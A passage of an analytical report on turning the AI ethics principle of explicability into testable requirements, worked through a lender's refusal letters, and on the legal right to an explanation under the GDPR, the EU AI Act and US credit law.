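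*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes critics who think the fifth principle, explicability, is unnecessary, at least in medicine, because its demands reduce to those of the other four. On that view, a doctor who relies on a diagnosis nobody can explain may already be failing to respect the patient's autonomy. Floridi and Cowls partly agree, since they present explicability as the principle that makes the other four possible.

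Canca separates core principles (autonomy, justice, and avoiding harm and doing good), which protect things valuable in themselves, from instrumental principles such as explainability, privacy and accountability, which are useful only as means. A developer may swap one instrumental principle for another. Canca considers explainability crucial for software that advises judges on bail, because judges and defendants need to engage with its results and monitor its fairness. Software that saves energy in a car can do without explainability, provided that developers test the software rigorously and drivers get the safety information they need.

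This gives the lender a quick way to decide where explanations are worth providing. Software that predicts a branch's staffing needs probably doesn't require them. For loan refusals, testing alone isn't enough, because it won't help an applicant find a mistake in their own record.

### Weighing principles or making them more specific

Suppose the board adopts explicability as a principle for refusals. It can't deduce what to do from the principle alone. If decisions must be explicable and a refusal is a decision, then the refusal must be explicable, but whoever writes the letter still doesn't know how to explain it. Principles also conflict, as when a patient declines a treatment that would help and the doctor can't both respect the choice and do the most good.

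The traditional remedy for conflict is balancing, or judging which principle matters more in the case at hand. The philosopher Henry Richardson objected to its "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding", as Furlan (2024) recounts in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*. Two people can weigh the same principles differently, and neither has a way to show the other wrong. In 1990 Richardson proposed specification instead. A person specifies a norm by adding clauses that say what to do, when, how, by whom or to whom. The additions must have substance and be relevant to the original norm, and anything that satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the old one. For example, "respect autonomy" might become a rule that doctors respect competent patients by doing what their advance directives ask once those patients can no longer decide for themselves. (An advance directive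 is a document in which patients say how they want doctors to treat them later.)

A rule can seem to meet the last condition and still fail it. Beauchamp and Childress once offered a shorter rule, that doctors should follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant. Richardson doubted that this was a true specification, and *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) gives a reason. A patient may have changed their mind without changing the document, and a doctor who then follows the directive obeys the rule but does not respect the patient's autonomy.

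Anyone who writes a requirement can test it by asking whether somebody could meet it and still defeat its purpose. The requirement "Every letter lists the four features with the largest SHAP values" fails this test because a lender could comply by sending a list of variable names that no applicant understands.

*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* defends balancing principles against each other, arguing that specified rules hide the reasoning behind them. For cases where parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds, Beauchamp specified that doctors must respect the refusal unless it amounts to abuse or neglect or violates the child's rights. This rule removes the conflict, but it doesn't show doctors how much weight Beauchamp gave to the danger, the burden of treatment or the parents' authority, so they can't tell when a different case deserves a different answer.

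Furlan adds that someone must decide which principle gives way before writing the rule, so specification may only move the balancing to an earlier stage. Furlan also defends the view that no finite set of rules can capture morality, because new cases will always turn up in which following the rules seems wrong. According to *Principlism's Balancing Act*, specification and balancing both depend on some account of what is good for people, which the four medical principles don't supply.

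These are serious objections to specification as a complete method for ethics, but the lender still needs specification. An auditor can't check a judgment that each loan officer makes afresh, and applicants with the same finances should get the same treatment. Given the objections, the lender should record the balancing behind each rule so that people can reconsider it, and should give somebody the authority to depart from the rule in cases that nobody foresaw when writing it.

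### From hen welfare to square centimetres

Engineers can turn an ethical principle into a design requirement using the values hierarchy, which the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013 and restates in *Design for values* (2024). It has three levels: values, which are general ideas of what is good; norms, which define what respecting a value means in a particular setting; and design requirements, which are specific enough to build to.

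The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports an example about housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. That norm leads to two requirements, which are at least 450 cm² of floor for each hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. The value, norm and requirements form a hierarchy, which a designer can read downwards by asking what each level requires, or upwards by asking what each requirement is for.

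An inspector can check those figures with a tape measure. But housing can pass with only 450 cm² of floor per hen, which is less than a sheet of A4 paper (about 624 cm²). Whether that is enough depends on what welfare means. Someone who thinks it means hens living as they would in nature will probably want far more space, while someone who thinks it depends on how the hens feel may prefer to measure stress.

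Van de Poel calls this earlier step conceptualising a value, as distinct from specifying it. His example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as it can. If it means control, the app needs screens where people choose what to share and can change those choices later. If it means that information should flow only where people consider it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not an employer, the designers have to build in those limits. The Delft article criticises van de Poel's diagram for leaving this step out, and proposes a fourth level for it. That seems right, because the choice of meaning can matter more than any number set at the lower levels.

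The article also mentions a student who asked whether someone who cares about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel replied that the question is important but his method doesn't cover it. A lender could likewise write excellent requirements for explaining a black box without asking whether a readable model would have been enough.

The AI Ethics Impact Group, a mainly German group of researchers, proposed a similar scheme in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). It breaks each value down into criteria that define when a system fulfils it, then indicators that people can measure, then observables, which are the possible results. For the lender, the value might be transparency, and the criterion might be that applicants understand their refusals. The indicator would then be the share of test readers who understand them, and the observable would be a result such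 as 83%. The group suggested publishing the results as grades from A to G, like the energy label on a fridge. Grades help a buyer compare two products, but an auditor also needs a pass mark, which somebody still has to set.

### The lender works it through

The lender's board starts with the value of explicability and has to choose a conception of it. It could aim for openness and publish the model, but it decides that an explanation should help the person a decision affects.

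Sheh and Monteath make this more precise with three questions. Does the explanation come from the process that made the decision, or does someone construct it afterwards? Does it cover only how the model used the features, or also how training produced the model? Does it justify one decision, or teach people how the system behaves in general? The board wants to justify single decisions by how the model used the features. Because the lender now uses a neural network, the board has to accept explanations constructed afterwards and will need to check them.

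The norm becomes "A refused applicant can learn why and contest it." This wording involves a value choice, because it covers people who were denied a loan but not those who got one at a very high interest rate. The board could have included them.

Raper and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *EKIP*, advise developers to find such needs by talking to the people affected, because an instruction like "explain to stakeholders" is too ambiguous to build from. In their example, a patient who hears about a tool that predicts diabetes from diet points out that they eat well on some days and badly on others. The resulting requirement is that the system must accommodate variable diets. This identifies a real need and leaves the developer free to choose a design, but nobody could yet tell whether a system met the requirement. The lender also has to make its requirements testable, as in the table, where all the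 numbers are illustrative.

| Requirement | Owner | Test | Record | Value choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main reason in each letter is the feature that lowered the score most, compared with applicants who only just passed | Head of modelling | Recalculate 200 letters a month; at least 198 must match | Model version, comparison group, each feature's contribution | Whom to compare the applicant with |
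| The model approves the application after any change the letter suggests | Software team | Rerun the altered application before sending the letter; no exceptions | Altered figures and result | Which changes are fair to suggest |
| At least 80% of test readers can say what would have altered the result | Customer service | Trial with 400 readers before each new version of the letter | Letters, questions and answers | Who the readers are |
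| A reviewer who can reverse the refusal decides 95% of complaints within ten working days | Head of complaints | Submit test complaints, some of which should succeed | Dates, evidence, decision and reasons | How to trade speed against care |

The main reason given to the applicant with 26 points depends on the comparison group. Under the old formula, it was a short credit history when the applicant was compared with the average applicant, and the missed payment when compared with people who only just passed. The board picks the people who only just passed because it wants to show applicants what kept them from getting a loan. A board more concerned with describing the lender's customers as a whole might have picked the average applicant.

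Rerunning the model proves that a suggested change would have worked, but not that the lender should suggest it. The network might also have approved the applicant at a different postcode, but few people would move house to get a loan. If the lender excludes postcodes from its suggestions, however, applicants won't learn from them that their postcode affected the decision. The board could limit suggestions to changes that people can make themselves and publish a list of every feature the model uses.

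The precision of the reading test depends on how many people take it. If 40 of 50 readers get the answer right, the result is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. With 320 right out of 400, the range narrows to roughly 76% to 84%. An average can also hide poor understanding in one group. If 70 of 80 native speakers understand the letter but only 10 of 20 other readers do, the overall rate is still 80%. The lender could require 80% in each group, which would cost more and might mean a plainer letter for everyone.

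To check whether reviewers have real authority over complaints, a tester might pose as an applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment. A reviewer with that authority will correct the record and approve the loan, while one who can only forward the file to another department will miss the deadline.

The board can now read its hierarchy upwards and ask whether the lender could meet all four requirements while a refused applicant still couldn't learn why or contest the decision. It could, for example, if the applicant's debts were really 20% of income but somebody entered 40% by mistake. The correct score under the old formula would have been 36, well above the pass mark of 30. But applicants who only just passed have average debts of 42%, so 40% looks slightly favourable and wouldn't appear among the reasons. The applicant would get an accurate letter about a missed payment and never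 see the error.

The lender therefore needs a fifth requirement, that every letter show the recorded figures for the main features and include instructions for getting the rest. The data team can take responsibility for it, compare a sample of letters with the files every month, and keep a copy of each letter and any correction.

### When detailed reasons threaten a trade secret

Refused applicants might also want to try changes of their own. The lender's security officer objects that a competitor could pose as an applicant and copy the model. The old formula would have been easy to copy because it contains five unknown numbers, the starting value of 20 and four weights. Someone who saw the exact scores for one application and four altered versions, each with a different feature changed, could calculate all five.

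Van de Poel describes four ways to settle a conflict between values. The lender could optimise by putting a price on both sides, such as the worth of a corrected refusal and the cost of a copied model, though the prices would be largely guesswork. It could satisfice by setting a minimum for each value and accepting any design that meets them all. It could respecify the values by re-examining what each requires in this case. For example, an applicant needs to know whether a change would have altered the decision but does not need the exact score, and the lender can show its weights to a regulator as long as competitors do not see them. Finally, the lender could innovate by finding a design that avoids the conflict.

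In this case the last three work well together. The lender sets up a web page that runs altered applications on its own computers and answers only "approve" or "refuse", with a limit of 20 runs for each refused applicant. Twenty such answers would reveal little about a network with hundreds of features. (They would still reveal much of a four-feature formula, but a lender with a formula that simple might do better to publish it.)

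The record of this decision should include the conflict, the options the board considered, why it chose 20 runs, who decided, who disagreed, and when the board will review the decision. An applicant who runs out of attempts can then challenge the reasoning as well as the rule. This partly answers the complaint that specified rules hide how their authors weighed competing concerns.

Van de Poel warns that negotiated compromises tend to favour powerful parties. Refused applicants probably weren't present when the security officer spoke, so the board should consult some of them, or a consumer group, before it sets the limit. Canca's standard would make this a fairly mild conflict, because secrecy is at most a means to something else. She reserves the word "dilemma" for clashes between core principles, such as the one over whether to train a diagnostic system on people's medical data without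 their consent during a dangerous epidemic. She thinks a list of principles can't resolve such dilemmas, and that developers should consult an expert in ethics.

### What published frameworks leave to the organisation

Organisations rarely start from nothing, because governments and standards bodies have published frameworks for turning principles into practice. These frameworks differ mostly in how far down the hierarchy from principles to testable requirements they go.

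The European Commission's expert group on AI set out four principles in its 2019 guidelines, including explicability, and derived seven "requirements" for trustworthy AI from them. One of these is transparency, which is still a principle by this report's definition because nobody can check it as it stands. The group's 2020 assessment list comes closer to a testable requirement by turning the seven into questions, such as whether an organisation surveys users to find out if they understand the system's decisions. But the list sets no pass mark, so the lender could answer yes after surveying four people.

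NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk describes results for organisations to achieve. Under MEASURE 2.9, they should explain, validate and document the model and interpret its output in context. This covers both explainability and interpretability, which NIST defines separately. NIST lets each organisation decide what counts as enough.

The IEEE, an international engineering association, has two relevant standards from 2021. IEEE 7000 sets out a process in which a project team identifies the values at stake, ranks them, turns them into requirements and keeps a register that links each requirement to its value. The process resembles van de Poel's hierarchy. A company can follow it and still choose weak requirements. IEEE 7001 defines the result more specifically, grading transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, one level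 requires that they can ask the system why it has just done something, and the next requires that they can ask what it would do in a given situation. A buyer could write one of these levels into a contract, which would be much clearer than asking for a system that is "interpretable".

British guidance focuses on which explanations to give. In *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute describe six types. They cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, and what the organisation has done about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the system's wider effects. Organisations prioritise them according to the setting and the people affected. Using the guidance would help a lender remember that an applicant may want to know whom to contact as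 well as why the score was low.

In Canada, federal departments that automate decisions fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to the stakes. Higher levels carry stricter requirements, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The scheme doesn't cover private lenders, but they could take the same approach and set stricter requirements for systems that decide on mortgages than for those that decide on store cards.

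Most of these frameworks leave the final numbers to the organisation. This is partly unavoidable, since a single pass mark for explanations would hardly suit loans, X-rays and car software alike. But Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, point out that American defence guidance asks teams whether they have identified the end users and other stakeholders without saying how to decide who counts as one. The people who fill in the form then make that moral choice, often without the expertise for it. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that choosing only quantitative measures is likely to produce superficial compliance. The lender's 80% is open to this criticism, since customer service could coach its readers or write easy questions. Interviews with a few applicants who failed to understand their letters would be a useful addition.

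The fullest recent record of organisations trying to work all the way from ethical principles to testable requirements comes from AIOLIA, an EU-funded research project. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) describes six cases, which include doctors reading chest X-rays, engineers checking the safety of car software, and therapists using deepfakes to treat grief. In each case, academics and people with practical experience of the technology picked the relevant principles, broke each into components, listed measures for every component and then reviewed the result. For transparency, one component might be traceability, and the measures might include logs and documentation.

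The six teams produced 12 principles, 37 components and 175 measures, of which 101 were technical and 74 organisational. Most of the principles matched something in the EU expert group's list of seven, but the teams often divided them differently or used the same word to mean something else. "Safety" on the EU list is mainly about the system, while the team working on virtual companions meant the safety of the people who talk to them. Human oversight was a principle in one case and a component of other principles elsewhere, and auditability appeared under three principles. Bayerl and colleagues conclude that "a tidy principle-based framework is an illusion".

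The lender's records can link the requirement for a complaints reviewer to explicability, accountability and justice, so the lender doesn't have to choose one. But a company can't show it has covered "fairness" by ticking everything filed under that word, because some of the requirements for fairness will be filed elsewhere.

One team also noticed that people favour the measures they already know. Data scientists tend to choose technical fixes, and lawyers governance. If the lender had left the job to its modelling team, it would probably have got the recalculated reasons and the rerun suggestions, but perhaps no reviewer. The industrial partners found risk easier to discuss than ethics, so starting such a meeting with risk may be practical, though the company and its applicants don't always face the same risks.

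The 175 measures are evidence of what practitioners consider feasible. Some systems were still at an early stage, so their teams described plans, and the project held validation meetings for only four of the six cases. But Bayerl and colleagues asked every team how somebody could verify each measure, and answering that question turns "keep logs" into a testable requirement. For the lender, an auditor might pick 50 refusals from the past three years and have the lender reproduce the score for each.

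### Principles as training material

The companies that make language models also take a different approach, writing principles for the model itself. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and developers then train it on the rewritten answers. Much of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 explains the reasons for its guidance, and it relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules.

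In terms of the older debate, this approach is closer to balancing than to specification. Nobody derives a requirement for each situation in advance. The model weighs the considerations when a case arises, so it can handle situations that nobody foresaw. Richardson's objection to balancing still applies, and the model's account of how it weighed the considerations may also be wrong.

A sentence in a developer's principles becomes testable only when somebody writes a test for it. In Karvonen and Marks's résumé tests, for example, models instructed not to discriminate still favoured some candidates by race and gender. A lender that uses a language model can read the developer's principles to learn what the developer was aiming for, but it still has to run similar tests on its own loan applications.

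## What explanations does the law require?

The lender's board set the five requirements and could drop them at its next meeting, but it can't remove applicants' legal rights to an explanation. The leading EU case on what such an explanation must contain arose from a phone contract.

### A contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused to make or extend a contract with a customer known as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too poor for the contract, which would have cost €10 a month.

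CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it hadn't already told her, and lost in October 2019. The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", and the court found that nobody could understand from this how the score came about.

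That ruling became final, but the agency sent CK nothing more. She asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make the agency comply. The city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough, so CK sued again.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to CK. The expert said this had to include at least the personal data that went into the score, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. She had good reason to check it, because according to the information she had received, her credit was very good, yet the actual profile had led to her being treated as unable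 to pay €10 a month. In 2022 the court asked the CJEU how much of this disclosure the GDPR required.

### Does the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

Lawyers began disagreeing about what explanations the GDPR requires before it took effect in 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. Only recital 71 does, and it is part of the GDPR's introduction, which helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding.

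In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave people a right to general information about a system, but not to an explanation of a particular decision. Article 15 seemed to support them, because it uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which cover information that organisations give people before there is a decision to explain. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, replies that asking for access under Article 15 would then be pointless, since people would get the same abstract description again. France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation into national law, as State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) note in *The explanation dialogues*.

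On 27 February 2025 the CJEU decided that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It reasoned that people can't make full use of their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

### What the explanation must contain

The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the system is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used.

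The CJEU held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Most people couldn't use either, even if both were accurate. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far changes in the data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed such counterfactual explanations with Chris Russell after concluding that the GDPR didn't guarantee an explanation.

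A letter to the refused loan applicant could list the four figures in the score and state that an income of €36,000 would have been enough. A lender using the old formula could also include the sum, since a sum of four items isn't a complex formula. A lender using a neural network couldn't comply by sending a file of weights.

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal matter. A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not describe the procedure the lender applied. This is a problem for a lender that takes its explanations from a language model's account of its own reasoning.

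The CJEU treated errors in the data separately. Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data so that they can check it. The applicant whose data wrongly showed a missed payment could find the error in that copy, even if the explanation mentioned only income.

A company can't refuse to explain merely by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

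### When a score is already a decision

The phone operator refused CK, but only the credit agency knew how it had calculated her score. In December 2023, the CJEU had already addressed this problem in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Without this rule, the bank could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated, the agency could say that it had refused nobody, and the applicant would get an explanation from neither.

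The ruling doesn't define "strongly". A lender can't escape Article 22 by having an employee approve every score. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). But the rate at which employees agree with the software doesn't show whether their review meets that standard. A loan officer who agrees in 88 cases out of 100 may be approving scores without thinking, or may have read each file and reached the same conclusion.

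### What Austrian courts did next

The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves national courts to decide the dispute. The first well-documented order after its ruling came from Austria's Federal Administrative Court on 28 May 2025, in a case about another person's complaint against a credit agency. PPC Land, a trade publication, describes it in *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The agency had answered a request for information with three pages and denied making automated decisions. During the proceedings, it emerged that the agency had sent companies scores for this person in 2016 and 2018, which indicated "very good creditworthiness".

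The court rejected the agency's trade secret claim because the agency had never specified what was secret or submitted it for review, despite repeated requests. It gave the agency four weeks to provide proper information. By then, almost six and a half years had passed since the complaint.

Two weeks after the CJEU's judgment, the data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit agencies that a general description of their methods would probably no longer be enough. The explanation has to address the individual case, and agencies that don't comply can be fined. Later that year, the Datenschutzbehörde found that another agency, KSV1870, had breached the GDPR's rules on information and automated decisions, in a case that also involved an energy supplier. KSV1870 too got four weeks to provide full information.

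Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since limited who can use the right. In 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score, and he later asked the agency to explain it. A lower court ruled in his favour because such a score could lead a shop to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling on 11 June 2026. It held that the lower court should have established that a specific decision relied on the score and significantly affected him, not just that somebody might have used the score against him.

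Someone with a refusal letter can meet this test fairly easily, but a customer whom an online shop offers only payment in advance, without explanation, may never learn that there was a decision. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth made part of the test easier to meet. It held that if a company pays for an agency's scores, courts should presume that its decision depended on the score unless someone proves otherwise, though there must still be a decision. Kellner and Legath (2025) report that a court has sent the CJEU further questions about automated credit scoring, so the CJEU will probably have to say more.

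### A pyrrhic victory?

One legal commentary on the 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment calls it "a pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions. They gain a right to an explanation they can understand, but the judgment excludes in-depth technical information and sends disputes about secrets through a burdensome procedure. Both make it harder for people to assess a system independently.

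CK's case supports this criticism. She had received information that contradicted how the agency had actually rated her, and the expert had designed his list so that she could find this out herself. The CJEU agreed that the agency must explain the contradiction, but it didn't adopt the list. A short explanation in plain language can be wrong without the reader noticing. For example, an applicant who is told that an income of €36,000 would have been enough can't check this without access to the model.

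*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, is more positive, because agencies that had long refused to reveal how they weight people's data must now reveal it to an authority, even if consumers still can't demand the weights directly. This seems the better view as long as the authority examines what it receives. Few applicants could have checked a formula with hundreds of features, but an authority can hire someone who can. The critics are right, however, that applicants now depend on the authority's time and skill.

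### Who owes what to whom in the EU

The GDPR isn't the only EU law that requires explanations. The others apply to different organisations and at different times.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What they must provide | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation responsible for the data, such as a lender or credit agency | The person, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | May 2018 |
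| GDPR, Article 22 | The same organisation | A person subject to a solely automated decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | A consumer whose credit check involved automated processing | An explanation and a human review, on request | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer of a high-risk system | The deployer | Instructions for interpreting and using the output | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
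| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The affected person, on request | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputable |

The Consumer Credit Directive is the most useful of these to a refused borrower. Its Article 18 applies whenever a credit check "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by showing that an officer made the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and for a person to review the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell the consumer without delay, mention any automated processing, and explain how to contest the result. The directive takes effect through national laws and doesn't cover mortgages.

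The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, classes credit scoring and recruitment software as high-risk. Article 13 requires the developer to explain the system to the deployer, and Article 86 requires the deployer to explain decisions to the people affected. A lender that buys a black-box system therefore needs the developer's explanation before it can explain its decisions to loan applicants.

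Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Radtke concludes that, given the CJEU's broad reading of the GDPR, Article 86 adds little beyond requiring deployers to explain the AI system's role. He thinks the two laws cover nearly the same decisions. But Article 22 of the GDPR is limited to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, whereas Article 86 covers any significant decision based on a high-risk system's output. If a recruiter seriously considers a software ranking before rejecting a job applicant, the applicant might have a claim only under Article 86.

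It is uncertain when that right begins to apply. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for credit scoring and recruitment. The delay, as the European Commission proposed it, covered the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading the right already applies.

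However, the right exists only for high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of those three sections. A deployer could argue that no system has that legal status yet, so nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. The deployer's argument is probably good enough to delay the right in practice, at least until a court rejects it. Loan applicants would lose little from the delay because the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive cover most of them, but job applicants would lose more.

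### Specific reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant a statement of specific reasons, or tell them that they can request one. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to send the notice. The lender can't merely write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

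Under the official commentary on Regulation B, when a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors the system actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

To choose the reasons, the lender may identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The commentary expressly accepts both methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results to either. The running example uses the same two comparison groups.

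Two lenders with the same model could therefore send this applicant different notices, one giving credit history as the main reason and the other giving the missed payment, and both would comply. Neither would have to name its comparison group. The lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of credit history" without adding that the history was too short. The EU's rules require more, because the explanation must leave the applicant understanding how the lender used their data. The American rules have the advantages that an examiner can check compliance with arithmetic and that applicants receive something useful even if they don't know their rights.

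In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, said in a circular that lenders can't use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on a sample form. If a lender reduced someone's credit because of where they shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

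The withdrawal didn't change the Act, Regulation B or the commentary, so lenders must still give accurate, specific reasons even when they use a black-box model. But they no longer have the bureau's plainest statement of how the rules apply to AI, and they may reasonably conclude that enforcement is less likely.

### California, Colorado, Britain and Australia

California's rules on automated decision-making technology cover employment as well as lending, so, unlike the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they may help people who are refused a job. From 1 January 2027, when a business uses this technology for a significant decision about someone, that person can ask about the logic it applied to them and the outcome. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they may not apply to an employer whose recruiters actually make the decisions. The rules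 will probably help borrowers less, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers. Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Britain has relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions. According to Rijo, since 5 February 2026 organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. They must still give people information about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. So the change affects whether an organisation may automate a refusal more than what it must tell the applicant afterwards.

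Australia will introduce a more modest duty on 10 December 2026. Organisations will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in significant decisions, and what kinds of decisions those are. An applicant could learn from such a policy that a lender uses software to assess loans, but not why the lender refused their application.

### Do the usual methods satisfy the law?

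None of these laws requires lenders to use SHAP, LIME or any other method. State and colleagues asked legal experts what they thought of explanations for automated loan decisions at a fictional bank. These included SHAP values and contrastive examples, which show similar applicants who got a different result. They collected nine questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They didn't agree that any one method complied with the GDPR. They judged explanations largely by whether they would help the applicant exercise their rights, which is close to the CJEU's reasoning. They also discussed the conflict of interest when a bank chooses how to explain its own decision. The study suggests that charts made for engineers work poorly as legal notices, though it had too few participants to show what lawyers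 in general believe.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to measure how well explanation methods fit the law. They first worked out which properties each part of the AI Act requires. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 concerns one decision and must be faithful, stable and short, whereas the technical documentation that developers prepare under Article 11 describes the whole model and must be detailed. A lender therefore can't expect one document to meet both requirements.

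They then gave ten methods marks from 1 to 5 for each property. For Article 86, a method's score is

(faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

where each part is an average mark divided by 5. Robustness covers both stability and resistance to manipulation, with manipulation counting half as much. SHAP came first with 0.80. A method that produces short if-then rules scored 0.68. By the same formula, DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, gets 0.67 and LIME gets 0.40.

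These figures look more precise than they are. ChatGPT proposed the first set of marks, and Sovrano and colleagues revised all of them after consulting the literature. They didn't test the methods on applicants or ask a court. The ranking remained stable when they varied the importance of each legal requirement, but that doesn't test the marks themselves. SHAP received full marks for not missing relevant features, which is hard to reconcile with the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that a feature with a SHAP value of zero can still affect the output. Sovrano and colleagues state that a high score does not prove compliance.

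DiCE lost most of its points on stability, where it got 1 out of 5 because a second run may produce a different counterfactual. This matters less to an applicant, since different counterfactuals can all be true, but a dishonest lender could rerun the program until it got an answer that suited it. Still, the CJEU has specifically suggested counterfactuals and has never mentioned SHAP, so a European lender would be unwise to choose its method by this ranking.

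### What a regulator can check

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from a company, including the model's logic, so it can check things that an applicant can't.

The authority can compare what the company told the person with what it told its client. In CK's case, this would have shown that the agency's account of her credit didn't match the profile behind the refusal. The authority can also check a sample of refusal letters to see whether they discuss the applicant's own figures or repeat the same general paragraph. If a lender tells an applicant that an income of €36,000 would have led to approval, the authority can have the lender run the altered application through the model it used at the time. An American examiner can recalculate the points behind each stated reason and check that the lender used the same comparison group for everyone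 instead of choosing whichever group gave the more convenient reason.

Human involvement is harder to check. The authority can look at how long officers spend on each file, how often they depart from the score, and whether they have the power to. An officer who handles a file every thirty seconds and has never overridden a refusal is probably not making the decision.

The authority will find it hardest to establish whether an explanation leaves out something important, such as the effect of a postcode. It would have to run many altered applications through the model, which requires staff who can design such tests. It should also look at how the lender chooses what to mention, because a list of features that must never appear in letters would suggest that the lender is leaving out important factors.

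Deadlines are the simplest requirement to check. The GDPR gives an organisation one month to answer a request for access, and up to two more if the request is complex. An authority can compare the dates of requests and replies without understanding the model.

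## Do ethics frameworks change what developers do?

A data protection authority can fine a lender that ignores a request for access to personal data. Most ethics frameworks have no regulator to enforce them, so an organisation can adopt one without changing what it does. Researchers have tried to find out how often that happens, using an experiment, surveys and counts of what developers publish.

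### What medicine had besides principles

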